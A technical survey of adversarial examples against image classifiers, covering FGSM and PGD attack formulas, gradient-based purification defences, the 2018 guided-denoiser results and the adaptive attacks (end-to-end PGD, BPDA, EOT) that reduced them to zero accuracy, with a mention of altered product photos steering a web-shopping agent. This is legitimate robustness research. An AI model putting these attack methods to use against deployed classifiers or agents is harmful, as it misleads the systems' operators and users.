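# Projected gradient denoising as a baseline defence against adversarial examples, and the attacks that survive it

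## Adversarial examples, budgets and gradient steps on the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-studied case is the image classifier, a neural network that assigns a photograph a label such as "cat" or "truck". The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation, and it can change the label even when it is too faint for a person to notice. One defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. Another is purification, which leaves the network as it is and cleans each image before classification. One of the simplest purifiers runs the attacker's own procedure in reverse.

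Adversarial examples now affect more than classifiers. Vision-language agents act on screenshots of web pages, and strangers supply much of the content on those pages. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, built a mock web shop in which an attacker alters one product's photo so that the agent picks that product. With no defence, one of their attacks succeeded on 37 of 60 pages.

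### What the attacker may change

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to the original x but that the classifier does not give the true label. This definition requires a measure of closeness. Most digital images store each colour value of each pixel as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers then rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one grey level is 1/255.

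The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single value. Under an ℓ∞ attack budget of ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every value in the image by up to eight grey levels, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker can make a large change in a few places or a small one everywhere. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values each. For these images, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 grey levels to every value or about 127 to a single value. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so the two budgets are not interchangeable.

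Those figures are customary. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, uses 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. The same budget may be written as "ε = 8", "8/255" or "0.031". Lin and colleagues also test 64/255, a change that people can see, though their human annotators still recognised the products at least as well as in clean photos.

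Real attackers don't have to respect such a limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that these budgets match real threats poorly. They still defend the use of budgets, because a system that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

### The attack: one step, then many

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why a change of only eight grey levels can matter. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects add up and the output moves by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 picture at 8/255, that is about 96 times the average weight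 size. Random noise of the same size does far less because its effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly. A classifier's loss L(x, y) is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the true label y; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, holds one entry per value, namely the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. In training, engineers use gradients to adjust the network's weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image:

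x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so every input value moves by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. On CIFAR-10, this single step with ε = 0.1 gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15%. Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so this ε is not a fraction of the original 0–255 pixel range.

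For a purely linear classifier FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, and one long step can land somewhere harmless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any image that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection is just clipping, value by value:

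Π(z) = min( max(z, x − ε), x + ε )

A second clip keeps each value between 0 and 1. Suppose a value starts at 100 grey levels, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. Four steps upward bring it to 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, but clipping returns it to 108, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker instead follows the gradient scaled to unit length, and the projection shortens any perturbation that exceeds the budget without changing its direction.

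This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Although the attack increases the loss, it is called descent because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. Mądry and colleagues usually start from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10 they trained a network against seven-step attacks with the same settings as the example above. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very close together. From this they conjecture that no attacker using gradients alone will do much better. However, they observed this on ordinary networks, and a defence that spoils the gradients can make PGD look weak without being any safer.

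### The same step with the sign turned round

A defender receives an image z, which may or may not carry a perturbation. Change the plus in the PGD update to a minus, and each step lowers a loss instead of raising it:

zₜ₊₁ = Π( zₜ − γ · sign(∇L_sub(zₜ)) )

This is projected gradient purification, with step size γ. Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) print the attack and the purifier side by side in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, and the two loops differ only in the sign, the loss and the clipping range.

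The defender needs a different loss from the attacker's because L(x, y) depends on the true label y, which the defender is trying to predict. The defender also lacks the clean image, so the clipping range has to be centred on the received image. The attack budget is unknown too, so the defender must choose a purification budget without it. If the purification budget is smaller than the perturbation, the purifier cannot recover the clean image, but it may still move the received image back across the boundary between two labels, which is enough for correct classification. If the purification budget is large, the purifier can add substantial errors of its own. With both budgets at 8/255, a purified pixel value can end up 16 grey levels from its clean value.

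In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) use "PGD" to mean "pixel guided denoiser", a network they trained to restore the clean pixels. It runs once per image, with no gradient steps at test time. From here on, PGD means only the projected gradient attack, and "pixel guided denoiser" is written out in full.

### Losses that need no label

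Purifiers differ most in their choice of substitute loss L_sub. A smoothness loss such as total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The idea is that perturbations resemble fine grain, while photographs consist largely of even patches with a few sharp edges.

Some purifiers use a generator, a network trained on clean images to turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. The defender searches for the code whose picture best matches the received image, then classifies that picture instead. Defense-GAN (2018) works this way. It takes gradient steps on the code rather than the pixels, so it resembles the PGD attack less closely than the other purifiers do.

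A self-supervised loss is computed on a side task whose answer comes from the image itself. For example, the image can be rotated by a known angle, which the network then has to predict. Shi and colleagues reason that a perturbation that disrupts the network's internal representation will disrupt both the side task and the classification, so repairing one should help repair the other.

A defence can also build its loss from the classifier's own outputs, with no extra network. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examines two such designs. The "anti-adversary" lowers the loss for whatever label the classifier currently predicts. If that label is already wrong, this only raises the classifier's confidence in the mistake. Hedge Defense raises the loss summed over all labels, on the theory that a wrong prediction has steeper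 gradients around it and changes sooner than a right one.

The remaining family works with image density, an estimate of how probable a picture is among natural pictures, and moves the input towards higher probability. Current versions use diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from images. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, start from an objective with two parts, a fidelity term for distance from the received image and a weighted penalty for looking unnatural. The link between denoising and density is Tweedie's formula:

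D(y, σ) = y + σ² · ∇ log p(y)

In this formula, D is the denoiser's output for a noisy image y, σ is the noise level, and p is the density of images with that much noise added. The denoiser's correction, D − y, therefore points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, so finding that direction doesn't require calculating the density.

Each of these losses is useful only if a low value goes together with the right label. Shi and colleagues claim only that a large auxiliary loss "often" implies a large classification loss. The procedure doesn't rule out an image that has a low auxiliary loss and still gets the wrong label, and an attacker who knows the auxiliary loss can search for one.

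### Counting what gets through

To judge whether a purifier helps, researchers compare it with the static model, which is the classifier without any test-time purification. The basic measure is robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the system still classifies correctly. Strictly, an input should count only if the system classifies it correctly under every perturbation within the budget, but checking this is intractable in general. Researchers instead run the best attack they have and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find perturbations that the first one missed.

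Robust accuracy mixes two kinds of failure, since some inputs were wrong before anyone attacked them. Residual attack success separates them. It is the share of attacks that work among the inputs the defended system gets right when clean:

residual attack success ≈ 1 − (robust accuracy ÷ clean accuracy)

The network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, so the attack flipped 1 − 0.458/0.873, or about 47.5%, of the pictures the network had classified correctly. On a test set of 10,000 pictures, that is 8,730 right when clean, 4,580 right under attack, and 4,150 flipped. The formula assumes that the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. If it does, the estimate is slightly too low, and the true figure can be higher still because the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. Published "attack success rates"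 may also differ from this quantity because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, papers differ on whether the clean image must be classified correctly.

A low residual attack success means little without the clean accuracy. A program that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 picture has a residual attack success of zero and a clean accuracy of 10%. Real purifiers move towards this extreme when they remove detail from the image. A pixel-guided denoiser tested by Liao and colleagues had a residual success of about 12% at ε = 4/255, against 81% for the static model, but it also cut clean accuracy from 76.7% to 58.3%. Lin and colleagues call this loss the "clean cost". For one diffusion purifier on photographs containing text, the loss rose from 4.0 to 35.7 percentage points when they shrank the input to the size the diffusion model expects, because shrinking destroys small lettering. Most inputs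 to most systems carry no attack, so this loss affects users every day.

### What the attacker knows

In an oblivious attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on the static model without knowing that a purifier stands in front of it. An adaptive attacker knows about both the purifier and the classifier and targets them together. The common label "white-box", which means full access to the model, could describe either kind of attack. Liao and colleagues call their attacks white-box but note in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the correct term. Lin and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the agent's model but not the defence.

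Even a trivial defence can work much better against attackers who are unaware of it than against attackers who adapt to it. In an earlier experiment that Lin and colleagues cite, JPEG compression lowered the success rate of attacks on a vision-language model from 93.3% to 21.6%, but the rate rose to 53.3% when the attackers optimised their perturbations through the compression step. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to an oblivious attacker a bare minimum that gives no reason to expect resistance to any other attacker.

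A defence may be breakable even if its paper reports an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the published defences they examined, although nearly all had come with adaptive evaluations. Purifiers are especially hard to attack well. RobustBench excludes any defence that runs an optimisation loop at test time, as projected gradient purification does, because such loops often make gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the classifier much safer. These defences therefore have no standard test, and the strength of a result depends on how hard someone tried to break that particular defence.

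Two techniques recur in serious attacks. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), introduced by Athalye and colleagues, handles steps that have no useful gradient. A purifier of the kind described here has two such steps, as *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) acknowledges of its own design: the sign function, which is flat almost everywhere, and the projection. BPDA runs the purifier normally in the forward pass, then replaces it with a simple approximation in the backward pass. Since a purified image g(x) looks much like x, the usual approximation is the identity, so the attack takes the classifier's gradient at g(x) and applies it to x. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to matter little over many iterations. With this and related techniques, Athalye and colleagues fully circumvented six of the nine defences they examined from a single 2018 conference,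 and partly circumvented one more. The identity is a less accurate approximation when the purifier takes many steps, so a failed BPDA attack is then weak evidence of safety. Wesego and Rooshenas instead differentiate through the purifier's whole inner loop, and find that attacks which do this improperly can make a defence look much more robust than it is.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a way to attack randomised defences. Many purifiers add fresh noise on every run, so a gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker runs the defence n times on the same image and averages the n gradients, which approximates the gradient of the defence's average behaviour. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) originally proposed the method to make perturbations that survive changes of angle and viewpoint in the physical world. Every step of the attack requires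 n runs of the purifier. *NADD* (2026), which evaluates a diffusion purifier, uses n = 20 and measures robust accuracy on only 512 images, but clean accuracy on the full test set. With 512 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about four points either way, so smaller differences between purifiers deserve little weight.

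## The 2018 ImageNet test of a pixel guided denoiser against guided ones

An adversarial perturbation looks like faint noise to most people, so an obvious defence is to train a network to remove it. Liao and colleagues at Tsinghua University tried this on ImageNet in late 2017. Their first denoiser removed more than half of the pixel error from a strong perturbation, but the classifier still got just as many images wrong. They then trained the same network with a loss measured inside the classifier, and accuracy returned almost to its clean level. By the time their paper appeared at CVPR 2018, two other groups had reduced the classifier's accuracy with the second denoiser to zero.

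### One network, four training losses

The classifier in these experiments is Inception v3, pretrained on ImageNet, and its weights stayed fixed. A denoiser D takes an attacked image x* and returns a cleaned image x̂, which the classifier then labels.

Liao and colleagues built two versions of the denoiser. The first, a denoising autoencoder, compresses the image into a much smaller representation and rebuilds it from that, which loses fine detail in large photographs. The second, a U-Net, also contracts and then expands the image, but at each resolution the expanding half receives a direct copy of the contracting half's output, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. The contracting half has five blocks of convolutions, four of which halve the width and height, and the expanding half has four blocks that restore the size.

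The U-Net's output is an estimate of the perturbation, written dx̂, and the defence subtracts it from the input:

x̂ = x* − dx̂

This spares the network from having to redraw the photograph. If it outputs zero everywhere, the image passes through unchanged.

In the baseline version, training minimises the pixel error, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the cleaned image and the clean original x:

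L = ‖x − x̂‖₁

The pixel guided denoiser does not use iteration or projection. It also has no purification budget, because nothing limits how far its output x̂ may lie from the received image.

The guided denoisers use the same U-Net and change only the loss. Two of them compare the classifier's response to the cleaned image with its response to the clean original:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

Here f_l(x) denotes the classifier's activations at layer l for input x. The feature-guided denoiser uses the last convolutional layer, and the logit-guided denoiser uses the logits, the raw class scores that the classifier converts into probabilities. Liao and colleagues saw a case for both, since the features carry richer information and the logits are closer to the final answer. The label-guided denoiser uses the classifier's ordinary loss on the true label instead of a comparison with the clean image,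 so it is the only one of the four that needs labelled images. In every guided version, the gradient flows back through the frozen classifier into the denoiser.

For training, the team took 30,000 ImageNet photographs, 30 from each class, and attacked each in seven ways, which gave 210,000 adversarial images. Four of the attacks were single-step FGSM, one each against Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet-50, and one against all three at once. The other three were iterative FGSM with two, four and eight steps, each against all three networks. Iterative FGSM is the PGD attack without the random starting point. The attack budget varied by image, from 1 to 16 grey levels.

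The test images were 10,000 other photographs, attacked at ε = 4 and ε = 16 grey levels. The "white-box" set contains FGSM perturbations computed on Inception v3 and four-step iterative ones computed on the three networks together. The "black-box" set contains FGSM and four-step perturbations computed on Inception v4, which was not used in training. Both white-box methods were also used to produce training images, so the denoisers had been trained on the same kinds of perturbation. All the test perturbations are oblivious in this report's terms, because none was computed through a denoiser.

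### Cleaner pixels, the same mistakes

The average pixel error before and after cleaning was as follows.

| Image given to the classifier | Clean | White-box, ε = 4 | White-box, ε = 16 | Black-box, ε = 4 | Black-box, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As received | 0 | 0.0177 | 0.0437 | 0.0176 | 0.0451 |
| After the autoencoder | 0.0360 | 0.0359 | 0.0360 | 0.0360 | 0.0369 |
| After the pixel guided denoiser (U-Net) | 0.0150 | 0.0140 | 0.0164 | 0.0140 | 0.0181 |

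The table's unit is uncertain. It lists 0.0177, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of at most 4/255 cannot average more than 0.0157. Values within a column can still be compared.

At ε = 16, the pixel guided denoiser cut the error of the white-box images from 0.0437 to 0.0164, a reduction of 62%. At ε = 4, it removed only 21%. It also added an error of 0.0150 to clean images, nearly as much as an ε = 4 attack does, yet accuracy on those images fell only from 76.7% to 75.3%. Errors of similar size can evidently have very different effects on the label.

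The next table gives classification accuracy in per cent, with the residual attack success in brackets. It also includes ensemble adversarial training, then the strongest defence for large images. That method retrains the classifier itself on perturbations computed from several other networks.

| Defence | Clean | White-box, ε = 4 | White-box, ε = 16 | Black-box, ε = 4 | Black-box, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
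| None (static model) | 76.7 | 14.5 (81.1) | 14.4 (81.2) | 61.2 (20.2) | 41.0 (46.5) |
| Autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3 | 51.4 (11.8) | 36.7 (37.0) | 55.9 (4.1) | 48.8 (16.3) |
| Pixel guided denoiser | 75.3 | 20.0 (73.4) | 13.8 (81.7) | 67.5 (10.4) | 55.7 (26.0) |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 (9.2) | 58.0 (24.6) | 72.4 (5.9) | 62.0 (19.4) |
| Feature-guided denoiser | 76.1 | 73.7 (3.2) | 67.4 (11.4) | 74.3 (2.4) | 71.8 (5.7) |
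| Logit-guided denoiser | 76.2 | 75.2 (1.3) | 69.2 (9.2) | 75.1 (1.4) | 72.2 (5.2) |
| Label-guided denoiser | 74.9 | 75.8 (−1.2) | 73.2 (2.3) | 74.5 (0.5) | 71.1 (5.1) |

The pixel guided denoiser was close to useless against the white-box attacks. At ε = 4 it raised accuracy from 14.5% to 20.0%. At ε = 16 accuracy was 13.8% with the denoiser and 14.4% with no defence, a difference small enough to be chance, even though the denoiser had removed most of the pixel error.

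The results for individual attacks, which Liao and colleagues report in their supplement, show a sharper contrast than the averages. For FGSM at ε = 16, the denoiser removed 74% of the pixel error, but accuracy fell from 23.9% to 21.8%. Almost all the gain at ε = 4 came from FGSM, where accuracy rose from 21.6% to 31.0%. Against the four-step attack at the same budget, accuracy rose from 7.4% to 8.9%, and the denoiser hardly changed the pixel error (0.0146 before, 0.0138 after). A second U-Net in the supplement did no better overall, averaging about 16% and 15% on the white-box set.

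The baseline did better against black-box attacks. It raised accuracy by 6.3 points at ε = 4 and by 14.7 points at ε = 16, and it cut residual attack success roughly in half. A perturbation computed on Inception v4 is less effective against Inception v3 than one computed on v3 itself, as the undefended accuracy of 61.2% at ε = 4 indicates. Many of the misclassified images probably lie just across a decision boundary, where removing part of the perturbation is enough to restore the correct label.

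The plain autoencoder shows that pixel error is a poor guide to whether an attack still works. Its images are so blurred that at ε = 4 they lie twice as far from the clean photograph as the attacked images did, so by that measure it should have come last. Yet it raised white-box accuracy at that budget from 14.5% to 51.4%, and at ε = 16 it beat the U-Net by 36.7% to 13.8%. It also greatly reduced accuracy on clean images.

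All three guided denoisers did far better. The logit-guided one had 75.2% and 69.2% accuracy on the white-box set, and its clean accuracy fell by only half a point. The label-guided denoiser has a negative residual at ε = 4 because it was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, so some attacks must have turned wrong answers into right ones. "Label leaking", which Liao and colleagues mention in their account of FGSM, may explain this. An attacker who computes the gradient from the true label leaves traces of that label in the perturbation, and a denoiser trained on true labels could learn to use those traces.

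The guided denoisers also beat ensemble adversarial training, using 30,000 clean photographs instead of 1.2 million and fewer than 30 passes through the training data instead of about 200. However, the table tests the adversarially trained network on perturbations computed against the ordinary Inception v3. When the team recomputed the attacks to target the adversarially trained network as well, its accuracy rose slightly, to 71.4% and 61.7%. An attack computed against a network should lower its accuracy more than one computed against a different network, so the rise is a hint that attacks of one and four steps were a mild test.

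### Error amplification

To explain why cleaner pixels did not help, Liao and colleagues followed the error through the classifier. At each layer l they computed the size of the disturbance relative to the normal activations:

E_l = ‖b_l − a_l‖ / ‖a_l‖

Here a_l is the layer's activations on the clean photograph, and b_l is its activations on the disturbed one. They averaged this quantity over 30 images that the four-step attack had perturbed at ε = 16, for four kinds of disturbance: the attack itself, Gaussian noise, what was left after the pixel guided denoiser, and what was left after the logit-guided one. The pixel guided denoiser clearly reduced the disturbance at the input. The remainder then grew from layer to layer, an effect they call error amplification. At the top layer it was far larger than the disturbance from Gaussian noise and close to that from the untreated attack.

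For example, suppose a score adds up four pixel values with the weights +1, −1, +1 and −1. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 changes them by +8, −8, +8 and −8, which moves the score by 32. If a denoiser removes three quarters of each change, it leaves +2, −2, +2 and −2. The average pixel error is now 2, but every error still pushes the score the same way, so the score is off by 8. Another denoiser might leave +8, +8, +8 and +8. Its average pixel error is 8, the same as in the attacked image, but the errors cancel and the score is exactly right. The first denoiser therefore has a lower pixel loss than the second but a higher loss on the score. The effect is far larger in a full-size photograph because small errors add up over many more pixels, which is also why FGSM works.

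The same reasoning could explain the autoencoder's results, though Liao and colleagues do not make this argument. Blur is a large error, but it has little to do with the direction the attacker chose, and the bottleneck discards much of the fine pattern that contains the attack.

With the logit-guided denoiser, the disturbance at the top layer was close to that of Gaussian noise. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because training had minimised almost exactly this quantity, but it does show that the training carried over to new images. The curves for the pixel guided denoiser are better evidence because its training did not determine what would happen at the upper layers, though they are based on 30 images and a single attack.

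### Helpful perturbations

The logit-guided denoiser did not achieve this by restoring the photograph. Its images contained more pixel noise than the attacked images it received. To see what it was doing, Liao and colleagues compared the true perturbation, dx* = x* − x, with the one the denoiser subtracted, dx̂ = x* − x̂, and fitted a straight line through the origin:

dx̂ = k · dx*

A perfect denoiser would have a slope k of 1 and no scatter. Subtracting the two definitions gives the error that remains in the cleaned image:

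x̂ − x = dx* − dx̂ = (1 − k) · dx*, plus scatter

For the pixel guided denoiser the slope k was below 1, so the cleaned image still carried a fainter copy of the attack. The team later remarked that doubling the estimate brings k close to 1, which means the slope was about one half. Half of an ε = 16 perturbation is up to 8 grey levels, and the static model's accuracy had already fallen to 14.5% at ε = 4.

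For the logit-guided denoiser, the slope k was above 1, so the factor 1 − k is negative and the cleaned image contains a faint copy of the attack with its sign reversed. The denoiser overcorrects, moving the image past the original photograph and away from the attacker's goal. The scatter around the line was also large, which accounts for the extra pixel noise.

Liao and colleagues conclude that the guided denoiser removes part of the attack and also adds a perturbation of its own that makes the image easier to classify. They describe it as an "anti-adversarial transformer". Projected gradient purification has a similar aim, but it searches for a helpful perturbation afresh for every image, while the guided denoiser learns during training to produce one in a single pass.

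Such a perturbation also helped a classifier that had not guided the training. On the white-box set, an undefended ResNet scored 63.3% at ε = 4 and 38.4% at ε = 16. With the denoiser guided by Inception v3, it scored 75.8% and 71.7%, about a point less than with a denoiser trained for the ResNet itself. In another trial, the team trained a logit-guided denoiser on 750 of the thousand classes and tested it on the remaining 250. Accuracy on those 250 classes was 73.9% and 65.7%, against roughly 15% without a defence.

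The slopes also suggested a cheap repair for the baseline, and the supplement reports it. The team simply doubled the perturbation that the pixel guided denoiser subtracts:

x̂ = x* − 2 · dx̂

White-box accuracy rose from 20.0% to 40.7% at ε = 4 and from 13.8% to 50.8% at ε = 16. Black-box accuracy reached 70.9% and 67.4% respectively, and clean accuracy dropped by a further 1.6 points to 73.7%. One multiplication, with no retraining, closed two thirds of the gap to the logit-guided denoiser at ε = 16 and more than a third of it at ε = 4. Liao and colleagues infer that the low slope is one cause of the baseline's failure but cannot be the only one. The headline gap of 55 points therefore overstates the effect of changing the loss, because a good part of it comes from the baseline subtracting too little.

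### A competition won on the average

The guided approach had its greatest success in a public contest. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest, which Google Brain ran in 2017 for the machine-learning conference NIPS. Teams submitted 107 defences and 156 attacks as programs, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 secret images, with perturbation budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16 grey levels. The attackers could not query or inspect the defences. The Tsinghua team entered four classifiers, each preceded by its own feature-guided denoiser, and averaged their logits.

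They won with an average accuracy of 95.3%. This is higher than any figure in the tables above, partly because the images were easier, since the organisers had labelled new photographs with an existing classifier and then checked the labels by hand. Kurakin and colleagues also report each defence's accuracy against the attack that hurt it most. The winner's worst-case accuracy was 11.8%, while the highest was 53.6%, from the defence that finished 24th. Worst-case accuracy matters more for security than the average because an attacker needs only one method that works. Here, a team that had never seen the winning defence broke it on most images.

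Tests with stronger transferred attacks support the same conclusion. In their supplement, Liao and colleagues computed perturbations on five networks at once and tested the logit-guided denoiser against them. Against FGSM at ε = 16, the denoiser scored 70.5% and ensemble adversarial training scored 50.2%. They describe a large margin over adversarial training, but in the hardest of the four conditions, an eight-step attack at the same budget, the denoiser scored 59.4% and adversarial training 59.3%.

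Attacks have improved a great deal since then. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred transfer attacks under common conditions and includes the guided denoiser among the five defences it tests. The untargeted attacks computed on a single ResNet-50 had a budget of 16/255. Plain FGSM made the defended system misclassify 8.8% of images and iterative FGSM 5.9%, which agrees well with the 2018 results. The Tsinghua team's own momentum attack, which won both attack tracks of the competition, reached 17.9%. The strongest method, OPS, combines image transformations with random perturbations when it computes its gradients, so that the result depends less on the particular network used. It reached 98.1% without any knowledge of the guided denoiser.

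### Gradients through the denoiser

*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) responds to a footnote in which Liao and colleagues concede that their white-box attacks were oblivious, meaning that they did not take the defence into account. Carlini had helped define the oblivious attacker in earlier work as extremely weak and useful only for exposing defences that fail even against it. Athalye and Carlini argue that a serious attacker will consider that a defence may be in place and try to get around it. They add that even in a black-box setting, the attacker may know which defence is running and lack only its exact parameters.

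Their attack on the guided denoiser needed no new technique. The denoiser is an ordinary network without randomness, and every step in it has a usable gradient. Denoiser and classifier together therefore form one longer network, and the PGD attack applies to it directly:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(D(xₜ)), y)) )

The only change from the standard attack is that the loss depends on f(D(x)) instead of f(x). Backpropagation carries the gradient through the classifier and then through the denoiser to the pixels. Because the denoiser is differentiable and deterministic, the attack needs neither BPDA nor EOT.

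Athalye and Carlini used the code and trained models that Liao and colleagues had released, with a budget of 4/255, the smaller of the two in the original tests. Accuracy fell to 0%. A targeted version of the attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, succeeded on every image. At the same budget, residual attack success, as measured above, rose from about 1% under the oblivious attack to 100% under the adaptive one.

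The note also covers Pixel Deflection, a defence from the same conference that replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result. The replacement step has no useful gradient, so this time the attackers needed BPDA. Accuracy again fell to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time, counting an attack as successful if the defended system gave the chosen label in nine runs out of ten.

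*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) had reported the same result for the guided denoiser two months earlier. It first repeated the original kind of test at ε = 2/255 and found an accuracy of 75%, almost no loss. An end-to-end PGD attack at the same ε then reduced accuracy to 0%. The two groups worked independently and used slightly different attacks, so there is little doubt about the result.

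Uesato and colleagues also explain why the first test could not have revealed the problem. A perturbation computed on the undefended classifier exploits that classifier's weaknesses. The defended system is a different function with its own weaknesses, so even a perfect attack on the undefended classifier may fail against it. A high score may mean that the defended system has few adversarial examples, or only that they lie somewhere else. They call the gap between true and measured risk "obscurity", and for the guided denoiser the gap was the entire 75 points. They do credit the denoiser with real progress against attackers who have no access to the model, but the transfer attacks of 2026 have since made that judgement out of date.

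Uesato and colleagues recall a similar problem from 2014, when Gu and Rigazio put an autoencoder in front of a classifier of handwritten digits. The combination resisted oblivious attacks but was more vulnerable than the bare classifier to an attack on the two together. The account of helpful perturbations suggests why this can happen. A guided denoiser makes large changes to an image in response to faint patterns in it, and an attacker who can compute that response can look for patterns that trigger harmful changes.

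Adding a guided denoiser to an already robust classifier can make it much less accurate under adaptive attack. In their supplement, Liao and colleagues placed a logit-guided denoiser before the adversarially trained Inception v3, and accuracy under oblivious attacks at ε = 16 rose from 61.7% to 72.5%. But in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried the equivalent on CIFAR-10 with an adaptive PGD attack at 8/255, and the guided denoiser lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 7.9%.

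### How far the comparison reaches

The ranking of the two denoisers holds for perturbations computed without regard to either of them. Under adaptive attack the guided denoiser scores zero, so its lead of 55 points disappears. Neither Athalye and Carlini nor Uesato and colleagues attacked the pixel guided denoiser. But an adaptive attacker can always submit the same perturbations as in the original test, so it can do no better than the 20.0% and 13.8% it scored there. The pixel guided denoiser is also a differentiable network that runs once, and there is no obvious reason why it should resist the attack that defeated the guided one.

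The idea behind the guided loss has held up better than the defence. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) also places a trained denoiser before a fixed classifier, but its defence is provable, meaning that its robust accuracy comes with a mathematical guarantee. Pixel error, measured as mean squared error, was again not the best training loss. A "stability" loss, whose gradients pass back through the classifier, worked better. Because a stronger attack can't overturn the guaranteed accuracy, the advantage of guidance here can't be an artefact of weak attacks.

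The 2018 experiment is only indirect evidence about projected gradient purification, because no purifier in it took a gradient step at test time. It therefore doesn't support the claim that learned guided denoisers beat iterative ones. But it does suggest that an iterative purifier shouldn't be judged by how close it brings an image to the clean original. Reducing pixel error by 62% did not improve accuracy in this experiment, while an output noisier than the attacked image improved it greatly. This matters most for purifiers that minimize a smoothness loss, because that loss depends only on the pixels and not on the classifier.

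The slopes also matter for choosing the purification budget. The guided denoiser's slope was above 1, meaning it overshot the attack. When an attack uses its full budget, overshooting it means changing some pixel values by more than the attacker did. A purifier held to the attack budget by projection can't do this, and at best can undo such a change exactly.

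## How much of a perturbation must be removed

A denoiser removes part of an attack but also adds errors of its own, so the 2018 accuracy figures cannot show the effect of removal alone. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) separated the two effects in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*. They computed the attacks themselves, so they knew every perturbation exactly, which no real defender does. They deleted a chosen share of each perturbation, left the underlying photograph unchanged, and classified the result. Any drop below clean accuracy must therefore come from the part of the perturbation that remains.

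### Deleting a known share

Niu and colleagues tested ResNet-152, which labels about 79% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. They attacked 10,000 photographs with FGSM and with PGD, at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, then set between 30% and 80% of the perturbation to zero at random positions.

Against FGSM at ε = 8, deleting 80% of the perturbation raised accuracy from 11% to 17%, so residual attack success fell only from about 86% to 78%. Deleting half had almost no effect at ε = 4 or ε = 8. Even at ε = 1, deleting 80% left accuracy nearly 30 points below its clean level. Deleting whole patches instead of scattered values didn't help. Gaussian noise added to clean photographs as a control had no obvious effect on accuracy.

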